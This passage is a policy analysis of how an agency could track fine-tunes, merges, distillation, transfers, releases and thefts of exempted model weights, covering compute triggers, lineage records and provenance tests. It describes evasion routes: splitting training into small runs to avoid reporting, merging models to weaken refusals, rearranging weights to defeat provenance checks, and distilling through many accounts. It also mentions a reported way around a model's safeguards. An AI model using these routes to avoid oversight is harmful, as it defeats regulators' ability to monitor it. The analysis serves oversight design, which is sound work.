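Merging averages the corresponding weights of two or more models with the same structure. If one fine-tune is good at chemistry and another at programming, the average may be fairly good at both without further training. Merging a model that refuses some requests with one that refuses none may also weaken the refusals.

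Continued pre-training repeats the first phase of training on new text, in this case one-twentieth as much as the original run used. It can teach a model a new language or scientific field. It can also weaken the effects of post-training, so developers often have to repeat post-training afterwards.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher), without using the teacher's weights. The figure in the table assumes that the example model writes a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, and that a developer trains a published model with 30 billion parameters on them. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that the answers of students from the Qwen and Llama families moved closer in meaning to their teachers' answers, and that trained classifiers became worse at telling the two apart,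 though some differences remained. Similar answers do not prove equal ability, but a customer could evidently copy a good deal of a model's behaviour without seeing its weights. The student need not learn to refuse what the teacher refuses, because its developer chooses which answers to train it on.

### Triggers based on compute

Suppose the developer puts the example model through six successive fine-tunes of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, the same size as the continued pre-training above. Its training had already used 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, under a cap of 2 × 10^24.

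| Rule | Trigger, in FLOP | One fine-tune | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, ceiling on post-training | 10^23 per run | Below | Below, because the draft does not add runs together |
| MIRI draft, approval | 10^22 per run | Above | Six separate approvals |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 6.5 × 10^23 | Below | Below, even if added together (5.4 × 10^23) |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above | Above |
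| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 in total | Below (2.04 × 10^24) | Below (2.49 × 10^24) |
| The exemption's cap, if it covers later training | 2 × 10^24 in total | Above (2.04 × 10^24) | Above (2.49 × 10^24) |

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition has no rule for when successive jobs count as one run, so all six fine-tunes stay under the ceiling. Each needs the agency's approval, so the agency would know about them and could refuse the third or the fourth. But a developer could avoid the agency by splitting the same training into 60 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which the draft would require it to report. The definition also leaves out merging and simple rounding, because neither optimises the parameters.

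Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat models of different sizes unequally. An earlier consultation draft had set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Each of the six fine-tunes used thirty times that much compute.

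A relative limit becomes very generous for large models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is more than three times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The limit may also grow as successive companies modify a model. If three companies in turn each add just under a third of the compute used so far, the example model ends up with about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and none of them has triggered the rule.

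The guidelines set a fallback limit for modifiers who neither know the original model's training compute nor can estimate it. For a model below the systemic-risk level, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company making one of the six fine-tunes would therefore become a provider if it did not know the example model's total, but not if it did. Modifiers thus have a good reason to ask for the figure.

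None of this applies to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider later does to its model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This makes sense under the AI Act because that provider already has the duties, but under a moratorium the same rule would let the exemption holder keep training indefinitely.

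The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a running total. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the July 2026 version as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House text adds the computing used in the original run to the computing used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". A developer could not reset this count by fine-tuning the model six times, but the bill's threshold is about forty times the example model's final total.

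The bill separately requires a new transparency report after a "substantial modification". The term covers significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It does not clearly cover a fine-tune that changes the weights but not the service. The regulator would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, and could settle the question in them.

### Carrying the total forward

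A lineage record would close the gap between these rules. Each entry would list the parent's hash, the method, the compute used, the result's hash and a running total of compute. The first of the six fine-tunes would bring the total to 2.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer would have to ask for a higher cap before starting it. Splitting the work into 60 smaller runs would not change the total.

Merging needs more careful bookkeeping. Suppose the developer makes two fine-tunes from the original weights, side by side, and averages them. Each has a total of 2.04 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding those figures gives 4.08 × 10^24, which counts the original run twice. The record should instead add each distinct run in the model's ancestry once:

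merged total = 1.95 × 10^24 + 2 × (9 × 10^22) = 2.13 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Commission's counting rules do not mention shared ancestors. They leave out the compute used to train a teacher, so a student's developer could honestly report a few times 10^21 FLOP for learning from the example model, plus the compute used to train the student's own base model. Adding the teacher's 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP would be hard to defend, because almost any new model trained on web pages has been trained on some text generated by older models. The record could name the teacher without adding its compute, and the agency could use tests to decide how much the student had learned from it.

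Each line of descent should have its own compute total. If 10,000 clinics each fine-tune the original model on 100 million tokens, together they use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well over what remains under the cap. But no single model has received more than 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP of fine-tuning, and the clinics have done nothing wrong unless someone merges their versions.

For such small users, the paperwork could cost more than the training. If an employee paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on an entry, the entry costs $30, while the fine-tune itself costs $25. Across 10,000 clinics, the paperwork would cost $300,000 and produce 10,000 entries that nobody at the agency would read. Clinics might also object to disclosing which diseases they are working on.

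Software could do most of this reporting. When a clinic fine-tunes through the developer's service, the service already records the parent model, the method and the number of tokens, so it could generate the entry automatically. The agency could receive one quarterly summary for all fine-tunes below 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need 500 fine-tunes of that size in a single line to use up the 5 × 10^22 FLOP left under the example's cap, and the running total would show them even if the summary did not.

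A clinic with its own copy of the weights would need its own record, and a mistake in an early entry would carry through to every descendant. The European Commission avoids these problems by excluding nearly all modifiers. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then have to document only their changes and the new training data. Limiting the documentation in this way would suit an exemption well, since a modifier can describe its own training but may know little about the original run.

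### Triggers based on purpose and ability

A record of computing use will not reveal a $17 add-on that makes the model dangerous. For "high-risk" systems, such as some medical ones, the AI Act instead counts a change as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of someone repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk area.

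*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out that this test does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. But an exempted model does have an intended purpose, which is the one for which the agency allowed the run. If the permit is for medical research and the developer fine-tunes the model to write software exploits, the developer should have to report it, however little computing it took. Purpose is still a weak trigger on its own, because work on vaccines and work on pathogens can use much the same training data, and a dishonest developer would describe both as medical research.

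Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and fine-tuned versions instead. One of their methods compares ability profiles, and another compares answers question by question, which can expose changes that a total score hides. If both versions get 700 out of 1,000 questions right, the fine-tuned one may still have lost 100 correct answers in paediatrics and gained 100 in virology. The researchers don't specify how large a difference should count, which they regard as a question of policy and law.

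Testing every derivative model would be far too expensive. The 299 attempts discussed for the closing evaluation would cost about $50,000 in computing, or 2,000 times as much as a small fine-tune. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest cheaper indicators, such as the amount of data and computing, that might predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They knew of no method for working out limits on that change before fine-tuning begins, and doubted that one would appear soon. The agency should therefore be wary of approving a whole class of future fine-tunes because they look small on paper.

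A workable rule might require developers to run a short, automated set of questions on refusals and dangerous knowledge after every fine-tune. The developer would have to file a report and run fuller tests if the model had a new purpose, its answers changed markedly, or the total exceeded the cap. The developer would also have to keep the questions out of its training data, or they would soon stop working as a test.

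### Who files the report

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the resulting model. This is a sensible starting point, but it is less clear who counts as the developer when a customer uploads examples and the original developer runs the training on its own servers. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

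When an exempted model is fine-tuned, the party that holds the weights during training should file the report, because it has the resulting file and can hash it. A customer who fine-tunes through a service never receives that file.

| Situation | Who reports | Whose records can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption holder fine-tunes its own model | Exemption holder | The data centre's chip logs |
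| A customer fine-tunes through the holder's service | Exemption holder, naming the customer and purpose | The customer's order |
| A hospital fine-tunes its authorised copy | Hospital, to the agency and the exemption holder | The hospital's chip logs |
| A company fine-tunes its authorised copy on rented chips | The company | The cloud host's job records |
| A company trains a student on the model's answers | The student's developer | The exemption holder's service logs |

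A cloud host usually knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it may not know which model was running. It can confirm the size of a declared job but should not have to describe the job. If the host manages the fine-tuning itself and holds the decrypted weights, it is in the same position as the exemption holder's service and should report the fine-tune.

The exemption holder would keep the combined record, because it knows the original total and everyone who modifies the model deals with the holder. It should be liable for its own entries and for failing to pursue missing ones. Holding it liable for a fine-tune that a hospital deliberately hid would be unfair and might lead it to refuse all hospitals.

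### Comparing weights

Voluntary records of descent are poor. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no stated parent, and that the site does not verify the parents stated for the rest. A developer could also present a descendant of an exempted model as a new one, with a running total that started from zero. The agency would then need to find evidence of descent in the models themselves.

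The most direct evidence that one model was derived from another is in their weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. A test can therefore check for similarities that separate training would be very unlikely to produce.

However, some similarities are not evidence that two models are related, because networks of the same kind tend to develop the same structure. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, identify one such common pattern, remove it and compare what is left. On two sets of small models, their score separated every kind of descendant they tried (fine-tuned, pruned, compressed, and merged with LoRA add-ons) from independent models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated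 one, was 1.0, the maximum.

They also tried the method on public Llama 2 models and correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. That is encouraging, but seven correct rejections out of seven are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%, at 95% confidence. The score is also symmetrical, so it cannot show which of two related models came first. The dated receipt for the lodged hash could help establish the order.

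*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes a much more compact test, meant to survive continued training. It takes four tables of weights from each layer of the network, measures the spread of the numbers in each table, and compares between models how that spread changes from layer to layer. This reduces a 48-layer model to 192 numbers. Such a short summary is easy to compute and share, but two developers who followed the same training recipe might independently produce similar profiles. I would not accuse a company of a treaty violation on this evidence alone.

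The modelDNA tool combines four types of evidence. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, compares the sample with a database of known models and returns one of eight verdicts with a probability. It can withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak, which matters if an accusation could lead to sanctions. Its public family tree covers 55 models.

The tool can also work out the proportions in a merge. Suppose one weight is 1.04 in the first parent, 0.98 in the second and 1.022 in the merged model. Then the first parent's share, s, satisfies:

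1.04s + 0.98(1 − s) = 1.022, so s = 0.7

With many weights, the tool finds the shares that fit best overall. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. For another, whose mixture varied by layer, its estimates correlated at 0.999 with the published curve.

The agency could run such tests on a suspect model without holding the example model. The developer could deposit a 300-megabyte sample of the weights, less than a thousandth of the file, and use the hash tree to prove that the sample came from the declared model. A model this large might need a bigger sample, since modelDNA's figures are for much smaller models.

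A company that wants to hide a model's origin can weaken these tests in several ways. It can rearrange the model's internal parts without changing its behavior, so a test that compares weights position by position may miss the connection. Long retraining moves the weights further from the original's, and changing the model's structure may leave nothing to compare. But the company has to avoid ruining the model, and retraining costs money. The agency's biggest obstacle may be access, because a company that has hidden a derivative model is unlikely to hand over its weights.

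### Testing the answers instead

When the agency can only query a suspected model, it needs a test that works from the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes one that uses the order of the training examples. Every example leaves some trace in a model, but later examples partly cover the traces of earlier ones, much as newer writing partly covers older writing on a palimpsest, a reused parchment.

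Developers normally shuffle their training examples at random. A model with no connection to the run cannot reflect that order, even if it was trained on the same texts. The tester measures the suspect model's familiarity with each example and checks whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in the order. With 10,000 examples, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction. A correlation of at least 0.04 would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

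Because the test relies on the order of the training data, the developer has a reason to keep a record of that order and lodge a hash of it with the final report. Without the hash, a developer could invent an order that fit a rival's model and accuse the rival of copying. Extensive further training should make the test less sensitive, since the new examples also obscure the traces left by the original training.

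A developer can also mark a model, for example by training it to memorise a random string, called a canary, and later checking whether a suspect model reproduces it. This is a strong test because an unrelated model would not produce the string by accident, but the developer has to plant the canary before the weights leave its control. Someone who learned the string could also train the model to stop repeating it.

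Ordinary memorised text is less reliable evidence of a model's origin. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines tests in which a model is given the start of a known problem and has to complete the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed 54.6% of the problems in one set when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek fine-tuned models from this family on answers from its own R1 model. The study tested two of the resulting models, and they recalled between 0.2% and 3.4%, even though they had started from Qwen's weights.

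Recall can also suggest the wrong parent model, because unrelated models may have been trained on the same problems. The study checked the 346 problems that were long enough and found 15-word passages from 183 of them in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model.

### Distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen's weights on R1's answers, so the resulting models derive from both. A comparison of weights might identify Qwen but could not reveal R1. Thakur and Khoury's score is meant to detect inherited weights, so they count it as a success that the score groups distilled models with unrelated ones. When the score finds no match, the agency can therefore rule out very little. The test based on training order may not help much either, because a distilled model is trained on another model's answers, possibly without any of that model's original training examples.

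Marks in the answers are more promising. The developer uses a secret key to give the teacher's text a slight statistical pattern, which a student may absorb along with the content. *Watermark Basins* (2026) measures how often one such method leads to false accusations. It tests 100 keys on 65 combinations of model and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), none involving a student of the protected teacher. The false accusation rate closely matched the rate the tester had chosen.

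That lets the agency decide in advance how many false accusations to accept. At a 5% threshold, screening 1,000 innocent models would produce about 50 false accusations, so the agency would need a much stricter threshold for anything more serious than a request for records. But a stricter threshold would miss more real students. Rewriting the answers or mixing them with text from other models would probably weaken the mark.

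The exemption holder's service logs are a useful second source, but a customer can distill a model without conspicuous use. The 200 servers in the custody example can generate about 2.6 million tokens a second, and the student model in the table needs 5 billion tokens. A customer could collect that many over a month using less than a thousandth of the service's capacity, and could spread the requests across dozens of accounts.

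An exemption could require the developer to mark the model's answers from the first day of service, because any text customers collect before then would carry no sign of its source, and the developer cannot add a mark later. It could also require the developer to verify the identity of heavy users, and require customers to agree not to train on the answers without an entry in the lineage record.

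## Reporting transfers, releases and thefts of the weights

A transfer is any act that gives another party possession of the weights. A party has possession if it can copy the file or run the model without the developer's help. For example, a hospital must receive a transfer before it can fine-tune its own copy of the example model. Possession is separate from ownership. An investor who buys the whole company becomes the owner while the file stays on the same drives, whereas a thief who copies the file can run the model without owning it.

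An exemption could treat the common cases as follows.

| Event | Does someone new gain possession? | Who gives notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or licence that includes the file | Yes, and the seller often keeps a copy | Seller and buyer | Before |
| Hosting by a cloud provider | Yes, though the provider can do little without the key | Developer and provider | Before |
| Move to a foreign subsidiary | Yes, a separate company under another government | Both companies | Before |
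| Access by foreign staff | Only if they can take a copy away | Developer, by updating its access list | Before they start |
| Merger or takeover | The new owner gains control, though the file may not move | Both companies | Before the deal closes |
| Bankruptcy | A court-appointed trustee may take control | Developer, then trustee | Before filing |
| Seizure by a court or state | Yes | Developer, if the law allows | On receiving the order |
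| Public release | Yes, everyone | Developer | Before |
| Loss of a drive | Unknown | Whoever had custody | On discovery |
| Theft | Yes, and the developer usually still has its copy | Developer or host | On suspicion |

A foreign subsidiary counts as a new party because a court or security service in its country could order it to hand over the weights, even if the parent company objects. Foreign staff are harder to classify. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. For an exemption, a rule based on who can copy the weights would be more useful, since an administrator of any nationality could do more damage than a foreign colleague who can only send the model test questions.

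The custodian of a missing drive should treat it as stolen until it turns up, even if the weights on it are encrypted, because the key could leak later. A developer might also claim to have lost its only copy just before an inspection. The agency should keep the register entry for that copy open unless the developer can produce the evidence that a supervised destruction would have left.

### Access through an interface

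When a customer uses the model through a website or a programming interface, the developer's servers receive the question and send back only the answer. The developer can refuse a request or close the account, but it loses both powers once the customer has the weights file. Requiring a transfer notice for each answer would also be unworkable, because the 200 servers in the custody example could produce about 225 million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each.

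American officials long took a similar view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that view on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

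Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. By 1 July, Anthropic was saying the government had lifted the controls on both models.

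The episode did not settle whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, a question raised in a June essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power today. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models never leave the country and that only access to their abilities crosses the border.

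A customer with access to a model can still misuse it without possessing the weights. An exemption could address this with separate conditions on who may use the model and for what. Scher and colleagues likewise treat a ban on interface access for countries outside the treaty as a possible extra measure, separate from their rules on moving chips. But if customers can download a fine-tuned version or run the model on their own servers, the developer is transferring weights and should give notice.

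### The American export rule of 2025

The United States once wrote a general export rule for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The requirement applied worldwide and covered transfers between two parties inside the same foreign country. An exemption should also cover transfers within a country, because weights passed between two companies in one city leave the developer's control just as weights sent abroad do.

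The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had already published. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exception as one of three that made the rule largely symbolic. A developer might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but would not have needed one after putting the same file online. The exception is defensible in export law, since officials cannot usefully license something that anyone can download. In a moratorium exemption, the same exception would let a developer escape its custody duties by publishing the weights, which transfers them to everyone.

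Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the main compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A year later the rule had still not been rescinded, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

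The new rule mainly controls chips. For example, it requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The United States therefore appears to have no general export control on weights in December 2026, though the Commerce Department could send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Sending one copy to a hospital

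The MIRI draft has no procedure for transferring weights, but a developer sending the example model to a hospital could follow a procedure similar to the draft's rules for moving AI chips. Under those rules, a state must give the agency 14 days' notice, the agency must approve the move, and inspectors may watch. If the chips cross a border, both governments work with the agency on the route, custody and receipt.

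1. The developer applies at least 14 days ahead. It gives the file's hash, the hospital's name, the server that will hold the copy, the purpose and the date when permission should end.
2. Inspectors visit the hospital, compare its security with the level that the exemption requires, and find out who controls the organisation.
3. The agency approves one copy of one file in writing, or refuses.
4. The developer encrypts the file with a new key and sends it by courier or over a network, but keeps the key.
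5. The hospital reports the hash of the encrypted file. If it matches the developer's figure, the developer sends the key to a security chip in the approved server.
6. The hospital decrypts the file, hashes the weights and confirms receipt. The developer separately reports what it sent, when and to which device, and the agency compares the two accounts.
7. The developer records the transfer in its register, and the hospital opens a register of its own.
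8. The hospital now owes reports directly to the agency. It must report fine-tunes and suspected thefts, apply again before passing the weights to anyone else, and erase them under supervision when permission ends.

Matching reports show that the right file reached the right server. Anyone who intercepts the drive gets only an encrypted file, and the developer can withhold the key if the drive arrives with a broken seal. The reports cannot show whether the hospital copied the weights again after decrypting them, so the agency has to rely on later inspections and the security check in step 2.

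The draft presumes approval for chip sales between treaty members and denial for sales to outsiders. It is stricter about chip-making equipment, even between members. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, but a country could use the equipment to make chips for many years, even after leaving the treaty. Weights never wear out, so by that reasoning they should follow the stricter rule. But equipment sales need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, and it would be excessive to ask the United States and China to agree on every transfer to a hospital. The agency could decide each case itself, with no presumption for transfers between members and a presumption of denial for all others.

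The draft also allows emergency chip transfers, with notice as soon as practicable and a check afterwards. Weights need a narrower exception because inspectors can count chips after an evacuation but cannot tell whether someone made an extra copy of the weights on the way. In an emergency, the developer should be allowed to move the weights only to a backup site the agency has already approved.

### Sales, bankruptcies and court orders

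A takeover may change who controls the weights even if no files move. Under the July 2026 House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to renew its registration by the date on which ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else. The registration covers the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but the developer would not have to report who had acquired the model or where the copies were. An exemption should require the buyer to apply before the deal closes and to take over the register of copies, and inspectors should check the copies on the day of the handover.

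Bankruptcy is harder because the developer may have no money or staff left. Character.AI, which runs AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the sale, the company promised that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two state attorneys general had earlier objected to a sale of users' chats.

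A companion service needs a model to run, so the buyer presumably also acquires any weights the company holds. If those weights were trained under an exemption, the agency would need the right to object to the buyer, much as the attorneys general objected to the sale of chats. The trustee would want the highest price for the creditors, and under a moratorium the highest bidder might be someone who could not legally train such a model.

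To prevent that, the exemption could state from the beginning that its duties bind anyone who holds the weights, including a trustee. The developer could also pay a deposit before training starts, to cover guards, storage and supervised destruction if it goes bankrupt. If no buyer passed the agency's checks, the trustee would have to destroy the weights or place them under seal. Creditors would lose some money, but they would have known of the condition when they made their loans. A hospital with an authorised copy could keep using it after the bankruptcy, because it owes its duties to the agency rather than to the developer.

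A court might demand the weights as evidence. The developer should notify the agency as soon as it receives the order and ask the court to let experts test the model on site. National security orders can forbid the recipient from telling anyone about them, which would force the developer to break either the order or the terms of the exemption. Only governments could resolve this conflict, by promising in the treaty to tell the agency whenever they seize exempted weights, though a government that wanted the weights for itself might break that promise.

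### Public release

Publishing the weights makes them available to anyone and ends the developer's custody. The developer can no longer count copies, check recipients or recall the file. The agency would close the register and keep the hash, which downloaders could use to check that their copies were genuine.

The main argument for banning publication is that it can't be undone. If someone discovers a year later that a published model can help build a weapon, neither the developer nor the agency can withdraw it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

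Supporters of open models reply that closed ones leave too much power with a few companies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, made this argument in 2024, warning that concentrated access could hold back innovation. It also suggested that open models might be easier for people building systems on them to examine. A moratorium would strengthen the point about concentration, because holders of exemptions might be the only organisations with new large models. The agency administering the moratorium could let outside researchers study the weights at the developer's site. That would meet part of the need for scrutiny, but would do little for a small company that wanted to build a competing product.

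Others doubt that governments can contain this technology at all. According to an essay in Lawfare, the day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download it and run it on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in preparation before the order, so the releases show that customers had alternatives, not that the order created them. The releases are also weaker evidence against a moratorium than against American export controls, since the MIRI draft would bind Chinese developers too.

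American constitutional law could be another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For an exemption, those protections might be a deadline for the agency's decision and a right of appeal. A developer that accepted a ban on release in return for permission to train would have a weaker complaint, though a court might still ask whether the government could demand that condition.

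Supporters of open models were winning the policy debate in Washington in late 2026. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, though the government did not plan to publish the text. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the omission partly to a campaign that Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association ran in response to talk of restricting Chinese open models. The article agrees that open models promote competition, but argues that the campaign went too far and that the reviews should cover these models.

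The agency would sensibly forbid the release of exempted weights by default, unless its tests show that the model adds little to what people can already download. The example model might well pass, unless it had learned something dangerous that public models lack. The agency should take longer than 14 days to review such an application, since it could never reverse an approval.

### Known leaks

Weights shared only with approved people have leaked before. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of an early-access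 customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

A developer could trace such leaks by planting a different canary (a memorised string) in each recipient's copy and lodging a separate hash for each copy. Changing a few weights by the smallest possible step would be less reliable, because compression would erase most of the changes.

Both leaks became known because the leakers put the files online. A spy or a criminal would keep the file private, and the developer might never see a copy. A reporting duty that began only when a stolen model turned up would therefore not apply to the most serious thefts.

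### Incident reports

In June 2026, FPF compared existing state laws with a federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act. It found that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. On that reading, a developer might not have to report a theft of the weights until someone had used the stolen model to cause such harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to the weights as an incident in itself.

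A second federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further by covering attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting | Must someone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Yes |
| New York | 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Yes |
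| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | No |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't cover the example model because it is too small. The AI Incident Reporting Act could, because the Commerce Department would decide which models it covers, based on their capabilities or other thresholds. That Act also has the better definition of weights, which includes anything sufficient to "substantially reproduce" a model. This should cover a compressed copy like the one leaked from Mistral's customer, even if its hash differs from the original's.

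The same bill would generally prevent courts and regulators from using a developer's report as evidence against it, though they could still act on evidence they obtained independently. This should encourage developers to report early, before they know whose fault the breach was. An exemption could not protect developers quite as much, because the agency must be able to move the weights or revoke the exemption when a report reveals poor security. It could instead waive fines for prompt and honest reports.

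Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An intruder may open the weights file without leaving a trace, and the developer could then argue that it had nothing to report. For exempted weights, the period should start when the developer learns of possible access, as with special reports in nuclear safeguards. A first notice within 24 hours could identify the copy and state how long it was exposed, whether the key was also exposed, and how much data left the site. A full account could follow.

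Those details can settle some cases quickly. Suppose an intruder had access to site A for two hours, and the site's outgoing connection carries at most 100 megabits per second. At most 90 gigabytes could have left over the network in that time. The example model takes up 120 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so the intruder could not have sent out a complete copy. The agency would still have to consider earlier intrusions and drives carried out of the building.

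If the intruder got the whole file, reporting the theft cannot recover it. The agency could send the hash to cloud companies and model-sharing sites, which could then block exact copies, though not converted ones. It could also warn other holders of the same model how the attack worked, and tell software companies about any flaws the model was known to be able to exploit.

After a leak as public as LLaMA's, the developer might ask to be released from its custody duties, since guarding a file that anyone can download protects very little. The agency should not agree automatically, because a developer that had failed to get permission to publish could then arrange a leak to escape both the ban on publishing and the custody paperwork.
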